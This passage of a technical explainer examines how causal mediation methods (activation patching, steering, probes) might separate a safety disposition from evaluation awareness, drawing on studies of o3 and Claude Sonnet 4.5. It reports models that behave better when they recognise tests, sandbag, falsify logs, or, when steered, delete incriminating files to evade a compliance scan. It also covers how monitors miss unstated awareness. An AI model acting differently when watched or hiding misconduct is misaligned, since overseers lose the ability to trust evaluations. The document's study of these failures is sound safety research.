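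Chen and colleagues also conclude that safety training tends to make models less helpful because safety and helpfulness require different activity from the same neurons. They trained separate models for helpfulness and found that about 15,000 of the most-changed neurons were the same as in the safety-trained models. In Llama 2, copying these neurons' values from the helpful model into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 but worsened its safety score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction improved safety by 12.9 and lowered helpfulness by 3.5. The other two models showed the same pattern.

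The safety neurons were the neurons that changed most, whatever the reason, so they are not a clean measure of a disposition against harm. If a safety round also taught test recognition, the neurons that carry it could easily be among the top 20,000, and patching would restore its contribution too. The percentages in the table are closer to an effect through Z and M together than to an effect along A → M → Y.

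The experiments also used fine-tuning that only rescales each neuron's activity, which keeps the neuron's meaning the same in both checkpoints. Developers usually change all the weights, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know how this would affect safety neurons.

### Interactions between the mediator and the rest of the network

The result of patching also depends on which model receives the patch. Writing the new disposition into the old model measures the pure indirect effect, E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)]. Writing the old disposition into the new model and measuring what is lost gives the total version, E[Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))]. They differ by the average of

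Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0),

which is the interaction that produced the missing 10.5 points in the homework example.

The gap can be large. In the worked example with binary variables, suppose the new model recognises every test that the old one did. Giving the old model the new disposition lowers its misaligned rate by 5.8 points, to 22.9%, as before, but giving the new model the old disposition raises its rate by only 2.2 points, from 11.2% to 13.4%.

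*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that this affects patching in general. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Information can therefore always bypass the patched component, and later layers combine it with that component's output in ways that are not simply additive. The researchers patched every attention head in both directions, using pairs of prompts within one model, and compared how the two directions ranked the heads. In GPT-2 small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the two prompts differed by a single word, but only about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation on those two tasks fell as low as 0.15 and 0.10.

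They also derived what determines the size of the interaction:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the mediator, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average curvature of the output as a function of the running total. If the two prompts are similar, both changes are small and the interaction nearly vanishes. A safety round that shifts activity across much of the network would make δ_B large. Two checkpoints also have different weights after the mediator, which the formula doesn't cover and which can create an interaction even without curvature.

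The two directions of patching understate the effects of different heads. In GPT-2 small's name-picking task, one head has a pure effect of 2.575 on the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, the largest of any head. Its interaction is −2.281, so its total effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Heads that detect repeated words show the opposite pattern, with a pure effect near zero because they matter only when other heads are using their output.

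The developers' disposition could be of this second kind. If only the new model foresees the harms, patching the disposition into the old model would change little. The developers might then conclude that the disposition played no part, even though it and better foresight together produced much of the improvement. Since they can run all four combinations, they can measure the interaction and report both versions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it.

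Patching several components at once adds interactions among them. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found that the joint effect of patching two components in GPT-2 small often differs from the sum of their separate effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues overwrote the 26 heads known to perform the name-picking task, the score gap fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they overwrote all 144 heads. A developer therefore can't estimate the effect of a disposition spread over many neurons by patching them one at a time and adding up the results.

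### Self-repair

A network may also compensate for a patch. If researchers disable one component, a previously inactive backup may take over, and the behaviour hardly changes. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so by a simple counterfactual test Suzy's throw made no difference.

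They pin components downstream of the patch to their pre-patch values so that those components cannot compensate. In GPT-2's name-picking task, patching without pinning gave the heads that contribute most to the answer an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for their backups. With pinning, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60.

Pinning does not always help. When the researchers built it into an automated search for important components, pinning every eligible component lowered all three quality scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the search better at finding components specific to one task, but worse on the other two scores. Backups also don't always behave as the rock-throwing story suggests. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main ones had about the same effect whether or not the main heads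 were working.

Pinning also changes what patching estimates, because it blocks every path from the mediator through a pinned component and leaves a narrower path-specific effect. The developers should allow compensation if they want to know how the new model would behave with its old disposition, since compensation is part of that behaviour, but they should pin the backups if they want to know what the disposition contributes when nothing replaces it. Self-repair matters most when they write the old disposition into the new model, because a network is more likely to compensate for a loss than for an addition.

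### States that the model would not reach by itself

The recipe requires the new model to continue from a state in which most of its activity is its own but test recognition comes from another model. That combination may never arise naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce unnatural states for almost any shape of natural distribution. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods produce unnatural states in practice.

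Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Such a pathway may by chance produce the behaviour the researchers expected and so seem to confirm their hypothesis, or it may cause changes that appear only on prompts they didn't test. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim, because a patch can be sound evidence about a whole layer but misleading about the steps within it.

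This is another form of the positivity problem from the earlier section. Patching can produce an estimate even where a statistical analysis would have almost no data, but the estimate is for a state that the new model almost never enters.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check for this problem. It records the normal range of each component's activity and flags patched values too far from the average. It labels a flagged value harmful if the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and harmless otherwise. The distance check is useful, but unless the distance is rescaled, the default threshold of 2 would flag almost every ordinary state of a component with hundreds of dimensions. The label is less informative, because a genuine mediator should also have a large effect, and a small effect on the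 tested prompts doesn't rule out the dormant changes that Grant and colleagues describe.

Preventing unnatural states may be a better approach. When Grant and colleagues trained an intervention on a seven-billion-parameter model, they added a penalty for patched states that departed from the natural distribution. The patched states moved closer to natural ones, and the intervention predicted behaviour as accurately as before.

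### Directions that differ between checkpoints

Patching between checkpoints also assumes that the same pattern of activity means the same thing in both. Prakash and colleagues note that their models could have come to encode the information differently. Studies of refusal suggest that safety training does alter the encoding. Researchers often represent refusal as a direction in a model's internal state, found by subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared these directions before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The direction changed, and the pretrained model's direction had only a limited effect in the assistant. Earlier work had found that the assistant's direction does work in the pretrained model.

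This asymmetry matters because the recipe transfers values in both directions. Writing the new disposition into the old model resembles what Prakash and Chen and their colleagues did successfully. Writing the old test recognition into the new model goes in the less reliable direction, and this step separates the intended route from the side effect. If the new model cannot use the old signal, the recorded disposition may be too weak, too strong or disordered.

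The refusal direction also seems to depend on the type of training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that include safety reasoning, and by learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In every model, the three methods produced refusal directions that differed from the base model's and from each other. Training on safety reasoning produced the most distinctive direction. The method that used pairs also used different prompts, which may explain part of its difference from the others.

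The developers could copy the level of recognition instead of raw activity. They would measure how far the old model's state lies along its recognition direction, then move the new model's state to the equivalent point along its own direction. This needs a common scale, so that a reading of 0.7 means the same degree of recognition in both models. As a partial check, they could apply the overwrite to prompts that both models recognise equally well. A large change in the new model's behaviour on those prompts would mean that the mapping between the two models had failed.

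### Confounding when locating the mediator

Before applying the recipe, developers usually have to find M and Z by comparing different prompts, and the topics of those prompts can confound the comparison. For example, harmful prompts may be about politics or drugs more often than harmless ones, so a component that responds to those topics could look like part of the disposition. The recipe's own comparison avoids this confound because it runs the two models on identical prompts.

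Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, looked for this problem in two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. They estimated how much each MLP (a block that processes every position in the text separately) contributes to toxic answers, with and without adjusting for topic. Adjustment spread responsibility over more blocks, so topic had caused part of the apparent concentration of toxicity. They call the experiments preliminary. They sorted prompts into only three broad topics, whose rates of toxic answers differed by at most about two percentage points. They had to compress the models' activity to 25 dimensions, partly to ease the conflict between positivity and a full description of each prompt.

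Matched prompts address the problem in the design of the experiment. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ by a few keywords, and patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. Across six models, patching MLP blocks in the late layers had the strongest effects, while patching small groups of neurons had no significant effect. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the null result as a sign that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but it fits at least as well with an effect spread over many neurons. A disposition that diffuse would be hard to overwrite without overwriting other things too.

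### A test with a known answer

Because of these problems, it is important to test interventions on models for which the correct answer is known in advance. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They first trained a language model on documents stating that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that show what kind of data a variable holds. Other documents stated that a certain cue always means the model is being tested. They then trained the model to write type hints in evaluation settings. As intended, the model wrote them more often when it appeared to be under evaluation.

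The researchers then tried to reveal how the model behaves when it isn't being tested by steering it, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal state as it runs. Steering made the model behave during evaluation as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present. They had taken the direction from the original model, before the extra training. This is useful in practice because training a model to behave differently in tests might also distort a direction extracted afterwards. The result also shows that a direction can sometimes transfer from an earlier checkpoint to a later one, despite the results on refusal.

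The test by Hua and colleagues is closer to a controlled direct effect than to the recipe. If the developers steered both checkpoints until neither identified a prompt as a test, the remaining difference in behaviour would estimate the controlled effect that matters for a release decision. They would have to choose the steering strength separately for each model, because adding the same direction to both lowers test recognition by a similar amount but doesn't bring it to the same level. It also doesn't give the new model the old model's recognition on each prompt, which is required to estimate the effect along the route A → M → Y.

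The test is also easier than the problem it represents. Writing type hints has little to do with harm, so a direction that suppresses test recognition is unlikely to disturb whatever produces them. A disposition against harm may share more with test recognition, so steering could weaken both. The researchers also knew how the model should behave if steering worked. Anthropic has steered its Claude models in a similar way, but nobody has an independent record of how those models would behave if they didn't suspect a test.

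The developers could check the recipe against the four-arm training experiment. In the worked example, the model trained only on the part aimed at the disposition takes the misaligned action on 25.3% of prompts. If the split is clean, patching the old model with the recipe should produce the same rate. Agreement would be strong evidence, because retraining and patching depend on different assumptions. A rate nearer 22.9%, the result of ordinary patching, would suggest that overwriting test recognition had no effect in the new model and that the recorded disposition still included the influence of test recognition.

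## Whether the measured channel is the intended one

Test recognition, Z, is much harder to measure than response length. Developers have to infer it from what a model writes or from patterns in its internal activity, and either can be misleading. When they measure Z badly, they credit the disposition, M, with part of the effect they meant to exclude.

### A detector that misses half the cases

Suppose the developers in the worked example with binary variables search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The model makes such a remark on half of the prompts it recognises as tests and on no other prompts. The true effect along A → M → Y is 3.4 points. The identification formula with the remarks in place of Z is as follows.

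1. The old model recognises 20% of prompts as tests and the new one 80%, so the detector flags 10% and 40%.
2. Among the unflagged prompts, the old model has in fact recognised one in nine as a test. The new model has recognised two in three.
3. On unflagged prompts the disposition operates 32% of the time in the old model and 63% in the new one, a rise of 31 points. Training directly adds only 20 points. The other 11 come from recognition that the detector missed.
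4. In the old model, an operating disposition goes with a misaligned rate about 20 points lower on these prompts, so the apparent effect there is 6.3 points. On flagged prompts it is 1 point. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, the two give 5.7 points.

The developers would attribute 5.7 points to the intended route when the correct figure is 3.4. Most of the excess came through the path A → Z → M → Y. Leaving Z out raises the estimate to 6.4, so a detector that catches half of the cases removes only about a fifth of the error.

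| Share of recognised tests that the detector flags | Points credited to A → M → Y |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 4.3 |
| 75% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 25% | 6.1 |
| 0% | 6.4 |

The first few misses matter most because the new model recognises so many tests. Even with a 10% miss rate, recognised tests make up 29% of the model's unflagged prompts.

All these estimates lie between the true value and the estimate that ignores Z. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, proved a similar result for the simpler problem of estimating one variable's effect on another. It holds if the errors don't depend on the other variables and the effect doesn't change sign between levels of the confounder. They also gave a counterexample in which the effect does change sign and the adjusted estimate falls outside the range.

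The condition on errors is more worrying here, because training can change how often a model mentions a test. Suppose the old model still mentions half of the tests it recognises, but the new one mentions only one in eight. The detector then flags 10% of prompts for both models. The developers would conclude that none of the improvement came through test recognition, although 14.1 points of it did. The formula would attribute 6.1 points to the disposition and the remaining 11.4 to a direct arrow that does not exist.

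Errors in measuring M usually have the opposite effect. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) recounts earlier findings that random misclassification of a binary mediator makes the natural indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large. If the developers measured Z perfectly but caught only half of the cases where the disposition operates, they would attribute 1.4 points to the intended route. If both detectors missed half of their cases, the estimate would be 2.3 points, which is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel.

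### What models state and what their activations show

Heidari and colleagues compared stated and internal awareness in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They measured internal awareness with a direction computed from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt suggested a real user and the other an evaluation. They then checked whether this measure could distinguish honesty benchmark prompts from real conversations.

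In every model the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and a probe at 0.7 gets three pairs in ten the wrong way round. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, so the result doesn't hold for just any direction. The probe may still be responding to format, since benchmark prompts also differ from conversations in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main factor, because their 16 pairs hold style and content fixed. Nemotron, the largest model, gives some reason for doubt. When they averaged the probe's reading over all the tokens of a prompt, Nemotron's middle layers separated the two kinds of prompt but put the honesty benchmark on the "deployment" side.

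Stated awareness was rare. The judge model scored answers to the honesty benchmark from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of it), and between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's answers scored 0. The two measures were also only weakly correlated across individual prompts, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

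The correlations are low partly because few answers score above zero. If a share p of answers does, and each answer counts separately, even a perfect probe can reach a rank correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, where p is 5.3%, that ceiling is 0.39, and the observed peak was 0.188. For Nemotron the ceiling is 0.07. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the two measures are unrelated, but they don't justify developers using one in place of the other.

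The stated measure also depends on the rubric used to score the answers. A second, looser rubric, which ran from 0 to 100 with only its end points defined, gave positive scores to 57–67% of answers from the post-trained Olmo 3 models, compared with 3–6% under the first, stricter rubric. Heidari and colleagues read 80 answers from four reasoning models, all scored at 75 or more by the loose rubric and 0 by the strict one. Only four of these answers explicitly mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others contained reasoning about an assigned role or the instructions, so the loose rubric was mainly adding false positives. Neither rubric has been checked against human readers.

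Some probes score better, but their scores can be less informative than they look. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) reached 92.7% to 95.4% accuracy on three reasoning models with probes trained on passages of reasoning that a judge had labelled as aware or unaware of being tested. In one of the models, accuracy was about 95% when the probe read the whole passage and about 71% when it read the last token before the model began to write. Much of the higher figure may come from the model's own written statements of awareness, and a probe that relies on those is little help in detecting awareness the model never states.

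To compare checkpoints, the developers also need the probe to measure the same thing in both. Heidari and colleagues recomputed the direction at each stage of Olmo 3's training and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random ones. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training were almost the same, with cosines of at least 0.998 between them. Between the base model and any later stage, the cosine was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

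One probe could therefore work for a safety round after supervised fine-tuning, at least in these models. If A is supervised fine-tuning, the probe's direction changes along with what it measures. But the direction stayed stable during the larger model's late rise in stated awareness, which is more consistent with the model mentioning tests more often than with it recognising more of them.

### When stated awareness disappears

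In March 2026, OpenAI reported a related change during the training of o3. During part of the reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test answers in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks in that stage were alignment tests. The researchers also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. Metagaming increased on capability tests too, and in at least one environment it did so while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

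They then compared the model at the end of this stage with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Environment | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
| Sandbagging without a stated goal | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | not given |

In the first environment, the model records readings above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Safety training appears to succeed there, but the researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or learned not to write its metagaming down. If metagaming had really stayed at 54.9%, the monitor would now be catching one case for every twenty it used to catch. Its error would then differ between checkpoints, and reanalysing the same transcripts could not correct it.

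The other two environments suggest that later training does not suppress all talk of oversight. In the sandbagging test, where a high score has an unwelcome consequence for the model, both this reasoning and the misaligned actions became more common. A figure for awareness pooled across environments would hide these opposite changes.

Changes in vocabulary also cause drift. As training went on, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to graders outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. A keyword search built on the early checkpoint would miss a growing share of cases. The model also used "evaluation" and "training environment" almost interchangeably, so even a careful reader could have trouble telling whether it believed it was in a test.

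### More than one kind of recognition

Even with a perfect detector, researchers would still have to decide what it should detect. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) distinguished two ways a model may describe a test. It may write that the user is testing what it can do, such as following complex instructions, or what it is willing to do, such as refusing a harmful request. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of the 55 harmful requests that had prompted the most remarks about testing.

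The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it described a capability test and 79.8% when it described a safety test. Awareness of a safety test was thus associated with a much larger increase in refusal than awareness of a capability test. These are correlations, and a more blatant request could well lead the model both to describe a safety test and to refuse.

To test causation, Zhuang and Aranguri took answers without any such remark, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a remark about testing and let the model continue. With a vague remark that the user might be testing it, the model refused in 58.7% of continuations. Four of the five capability remarks lowered this rate, to as little as 48.8%, and all six safety remarks raised it, to as much as 70.7%. The two framings therefore had opposite effects relative to the vague remark. Seven of those ten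 shifts were distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, though the strongest safety remark mentioned the model's "ability to refuse", which is close to a hint to refuse. The experiment also didn't include a neutral inserted sentence, so it doesn't show how much a remark about testing raises refusal compared with no such remark. A repeat on Olmo 3 gave similar trends.

A single Z is therefore poorly defined. Suppose the old and new models both mention a test on 20% of prompts. The old model describes a capability test on 15% of prompts and a safety test on 5%, and the new model reverses these shares. If the refusal rates above were causal, this change would raise refusal by 0.10 × (79.8 − 42.6) = 3.7 points. An analysis that adjusts for whether the model mentions a test would find Z unchanged and attribute those points to another path. The consistency assumption fails here because "the behaviour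 when the model recognises a test" has no single value.

Interventions have the same problem. Zhuang and Aranguri steered the model with the direction that Hua and colleagues had used. Among answers that mentioned a test, steering towards awareness cut the share with safety framings from 43.9% to 19.4% and raised the share with capability framings from 28.9% to 57.0%. The direction appears to change the mix of framings as well as the amount of test awareness, although steering also changes which answers mention a test. Abdelnabi and Salem built their steering edits only from remarks about being evaluated, but the edits also changed how often the models noticed that a scenario was fictional. In QwQ, that rate was 32% without steering, 7% when they steered away from awareness and 71% when they steered towards it.

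Developers could split Z into a capability part and a safety part, but they would need two detectors and more assumptions about which part comes first. They would also have to decide whether a remark is a measurement of Z or a step on the causal path. The inserted sentences changed behaviour, so remarks can have effects of their own. Yet when Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning just before a remark and let Qwen3-32B continue, the model produced the same kind of remark about two-thirds of the time. In this model, the prompt and the earlier reasoning seem to have set the framing before the model stated it.

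### Checks that a study can run

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with several measures of Z whose errors have different causes, such as a strict judge, a loose judge and a probe read before the model starts writing. If the effect credited to the disposition moves from 3 points to 6 as the measure changes, the developers know that the estimate depends heavily on how Z is measured. Agreement between the measures is weaker evidence, because they may all miss the same silent cases.

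Probes and steering both need random directions for comparison. Without that control, a correlation of 0.15 between probe and judge might have been mistaken for a modest success. The control matters even more for steering, because developers such as Anthropic use steering to suppress evaluation awareness in safety tests. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work by Read and colleagues in which unrelated vectors could match the effect of vectors built for that purpose. A study should also check whether steering along the direction changes the model's underlying disposition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four steering strategies from Claude model cards on the open model Kimi-K2.5. Only one, a contrast between fiction and reality, transferred, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness.

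The most informative check uses a model whose channel the researchers built themselves, as Hua and colleagues did. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, the researchers fine-tuned a model to behave differently in tests, then separated a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing the action. Steering along a recognition direction made the model act more as it does in tests without a proportional rise in remarks about testing, so a detector that relies on remarks would have missed much of the effect. Stating the recognition also seemed to reinforce the change in behaviour, which would again make the remark part of the path from recognition to behaviour.

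Such a model also lets researchers estimate the share of cases a detector catches, which developers could use to correct their own analysis. Where no such reference exists, Hochstedler Webb and Wells offer methods that estimate the error rates from the data, using a variable related to the errors. These methods assume that the detector's hit rate and its rate of correct negatives add up to more than 1.

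However, the correction can be fragile. In the worked example, if the developers know that the detector catches exactly half of the cases, they can subtract the missed cases from the unflagged prompts and recover the right answer of 3.4 points. Suppose they assume 50% for both models, but the true rate for the new model is 45%. There is no direct arrow in this example, so they can work from the misaligned rates alone, and they would attribute 8.8 points to the disposition, a worse answer than they would get by ignoring Z. If the true rate were 55%, they would conclude that the stronger disposition had *raised* the misaligned rate by 9.1 points. The errors are this large because the new model leaves so few prompts unrecognised that even a small mistake about the missed cases is large relative to their number.

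A safer practice is to publish the estimate for a range of detection rates, allowing the rate to differ between groups. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, describes how Jackson and colleagues did this when they asked whether medical events explained a difference in deaths between types of antipsychotic drug. They varied the share of events they assumed their records had captured from 25% to 75%, separately for patients who lived and patients who died. For some events, they attributed a larger proportion of the difference to the mediator as the assumed share fell, and the share assumed for survivors appeared to matter more. The developers would vary the detection rate separately for the old and new models.

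## Evaluation awareness in Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. On the company's main measure of misaligned behaviour, the model did more than 50% better than Claude Sonnet 4, the best-scoring earlier model. It also said far more often that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an experiment on how much the model's good behaviour depended on this awareness.

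Outside testers noticed the same change. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot of the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when asked to classify settings as tests or real use, the new model did about as well as the earlier ones. Training therefore seems to have made test recognition more prominent without making the model much better at it. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some of Apollo's tests, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of its low rate of deception.

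### Suppressing 14 directions

To find what had changed inside the model, Anthropic's researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder and compared how active its features were in an early post-training snapshot and in the final model. They used several sets of test scenarios, including synthetic traps that tempt the model to do something misaligned for its own benefit. On these traps, the feature whose activity grew most responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were also among the ten that grew most on at least one set. For the traps, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the growth can't simply reflect the model's own remarks about testing.

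The researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Four were the features just described, and six were features found less systematically, such as by checking what was active when the model mentioned a test. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. The researchers steered the model away from each direction as it worked through the scenarios. As a control, they did the same with ten random features.

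| Evaluation | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic traps | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the 100 traps, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing most of them led to misaligned actions on 1–5% of the prompts or on none, and suppressing the most effective led to misaligned actions on 8–9%. Suppressing random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, suppression led to one or a few misaligned actions.

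In one trap, the model discovers that a compliance scan may expose its misconduct and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When steered to suppress one of the testing directions, the model deleted them. Unstated awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about whether to delete the files, which is unusual even when the unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic allows that steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

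The researchers also suppressed the directions during 50 longer audits, in which another AI model plays out a scenario with the tested one. Suppressing at least two of the directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

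### Anthropic's inference

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models on certain tests, but not all of it. The argument has four steps:

1. Training strengthened the model's internal representations of test scenarios as artificial.
2. Suppressing these representations makes the model misbehave more often, while suppressing random features does not.
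3. The strengthening is therefore probably responsible for part of the fall in misaligned actions.
4. Even with the most effective suppression, the model misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4, so other changes must account for the rest.

There is good evidence that the representations grew stronger. Besides comparing features, the researchers exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4's and Sonnet 4.5's next-word predictions, which made remarks about testing more frequent and often earlier. However, they measured the growth in features between two snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, while the conclusion is about the improvement over earlier releases, which is a different training change. The features could have grown during post-training and still be no stronger than in Sonnet 4, although the testers' results make that unlikely.

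The claim that suppression works by removing awareness is less certain, because a direction may represent more than one concept. The feature for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to write the word "fraud". Many of the traps involve falsifying records or destroying evidence, so the feature could help the model notice wrongdoing as well as tests. Suppressing it would then directly weaken the model's disposition to avoid harm. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to encode ethics.

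Random features are a weak check on this point, because few of them are likely to have anything to do with harm. They show only that disturbing the model isn't enough to cause misbehaviour. They also matched the ten chosen features in strength, but not the four directions from prompt pairs, whose strengths varied.

To link the growth in features to the fall in misaligned actions, the researchers checked whether the features predict behaviour without steering. They sampled ten answers per trap from the earlier snapshot, for all 100 traps, because the final model gave too few answers without remarks about testing. Among the answers without such remarks, the four features that had grown during training predicted weakly, though better than chance, whether an answer was aligned. The prediction was even weaker when they measured the features on the prompts alone.

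Awareness could still have had a sizeable effect on the average, even though it only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. A feature that was equally active on every trap could not predict this at all, even if it prevented misaligned actions on many of them. But because the prediction is weak, the evidence for the causal claim comes almost entirely from steering.

The last step compares Sonnet 4.5, with its awareness suppressed, against Sonnet 4 without steering. On the traps, Sonnet 4.5 took 8 or 9 misaligned actions in 100 and Sonnet 4 took about 11, a gap that chance could easily produce. The research-sabotage result is much stronger, at a few percent against 40%.

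### Why 8 or 9 out of 11 is not a share

The experiment can't support attributing 73% to 82% of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the traps to awareness, and Anthropic doesn't make this claim. Those percentages come from dividing the 8 or 9 points of misaligned actions that returned when awareness was suppressed by the 11 points that Sonnet 4.5 had removed.

The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect that did not badly degrade the model's answers, and they excluded answers that a classifier marked as garbled. To calculate the share of the training change's effect that runs through evaluation awareness, they would have to return awareness to the level it had without the change. In the worked example with binary variables, that level is 20% of prompts, and the total effect is 17.5 points. The table shows what happens if the developers reduce the new model's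 awareness to different levels.

| Prompts the new model still recognises as tests | Misaligned rate | Rise, in points | Apparent share due to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no suppression) | 11.2% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 20.6% | 9.4 | 54% |
| 20% (the old model's level) | 25.3% | 14.1 | 81% |
| 0% | 30.0% | 18.8 | 107% |

Only the 20% row shows how much of the improvement came from the increase in test recognition. Stronger suppression gives an estimate larger than the whole improvement, because it also removes the recognition that the old model already had. Nobody knows which row corresponds to Anthropic's steering.

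The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 noisy results, which tends to make it too high. If every direction truly produced misaligned actions on 4% of such prompts, the highest of 14 independent tests with 100 prompts each would average about 7.6%. The exaggeration here is probably smaller, because some directions produced no misaligned actions, so their real effects seem to differ. The result could also understate the effect of removing awareness completely, because suppressing one direction may leave awareness intact along others.

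The samples are also small. If the unsteered model's true rate of misaligned actions were 3%, a set of 100 prompts would still contain none about one time in twenty. For the 50 research-sabotage prompts, the same would be true of a rate of nearly 6%. The researchers also always took the model's most likely next word on the traps, so each prompt gave a single answer, and they could have missed actions that the model would take only occasionally on a given prompt. Even if the unsteered rate is exactly zero, the ratio of 8 in 100 to 11 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 170%, assuming those two samples are independent.

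The 11% comes from Sonnet 4, whose data, base model and training may all have differed from those of Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 may also have depended on evaluation awareness, as Anthropic expects of its other models. If the same suppression raised Sonnet 4's misaligned rate from 11% to 20%, Sonnet 4.5 would be 11 points better with awareness suppressed in both models, the same as its advantage without steering. If suppression left Sonnet 4 at 11%, the advantage would shrink to 2 points. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because only Sonnet 4.5 was steered on the traps.

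Even with perfect measurements, suppressing recognition might not separate its effect from the disposition's. Anthropic suspects that recognising an evaluation may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, which is the arrow Z → M. The effect of suppression would then include misaligned actions that the disposition had prevented. With the invented numbers from the first section, a developer who credited 7 of the 12 points to recognition and the other 5 to the disposition would leave out of the disposition's share the 2 points that pass through both, and wrongly include the 1 point that passes through neither.

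### What the experiment supports

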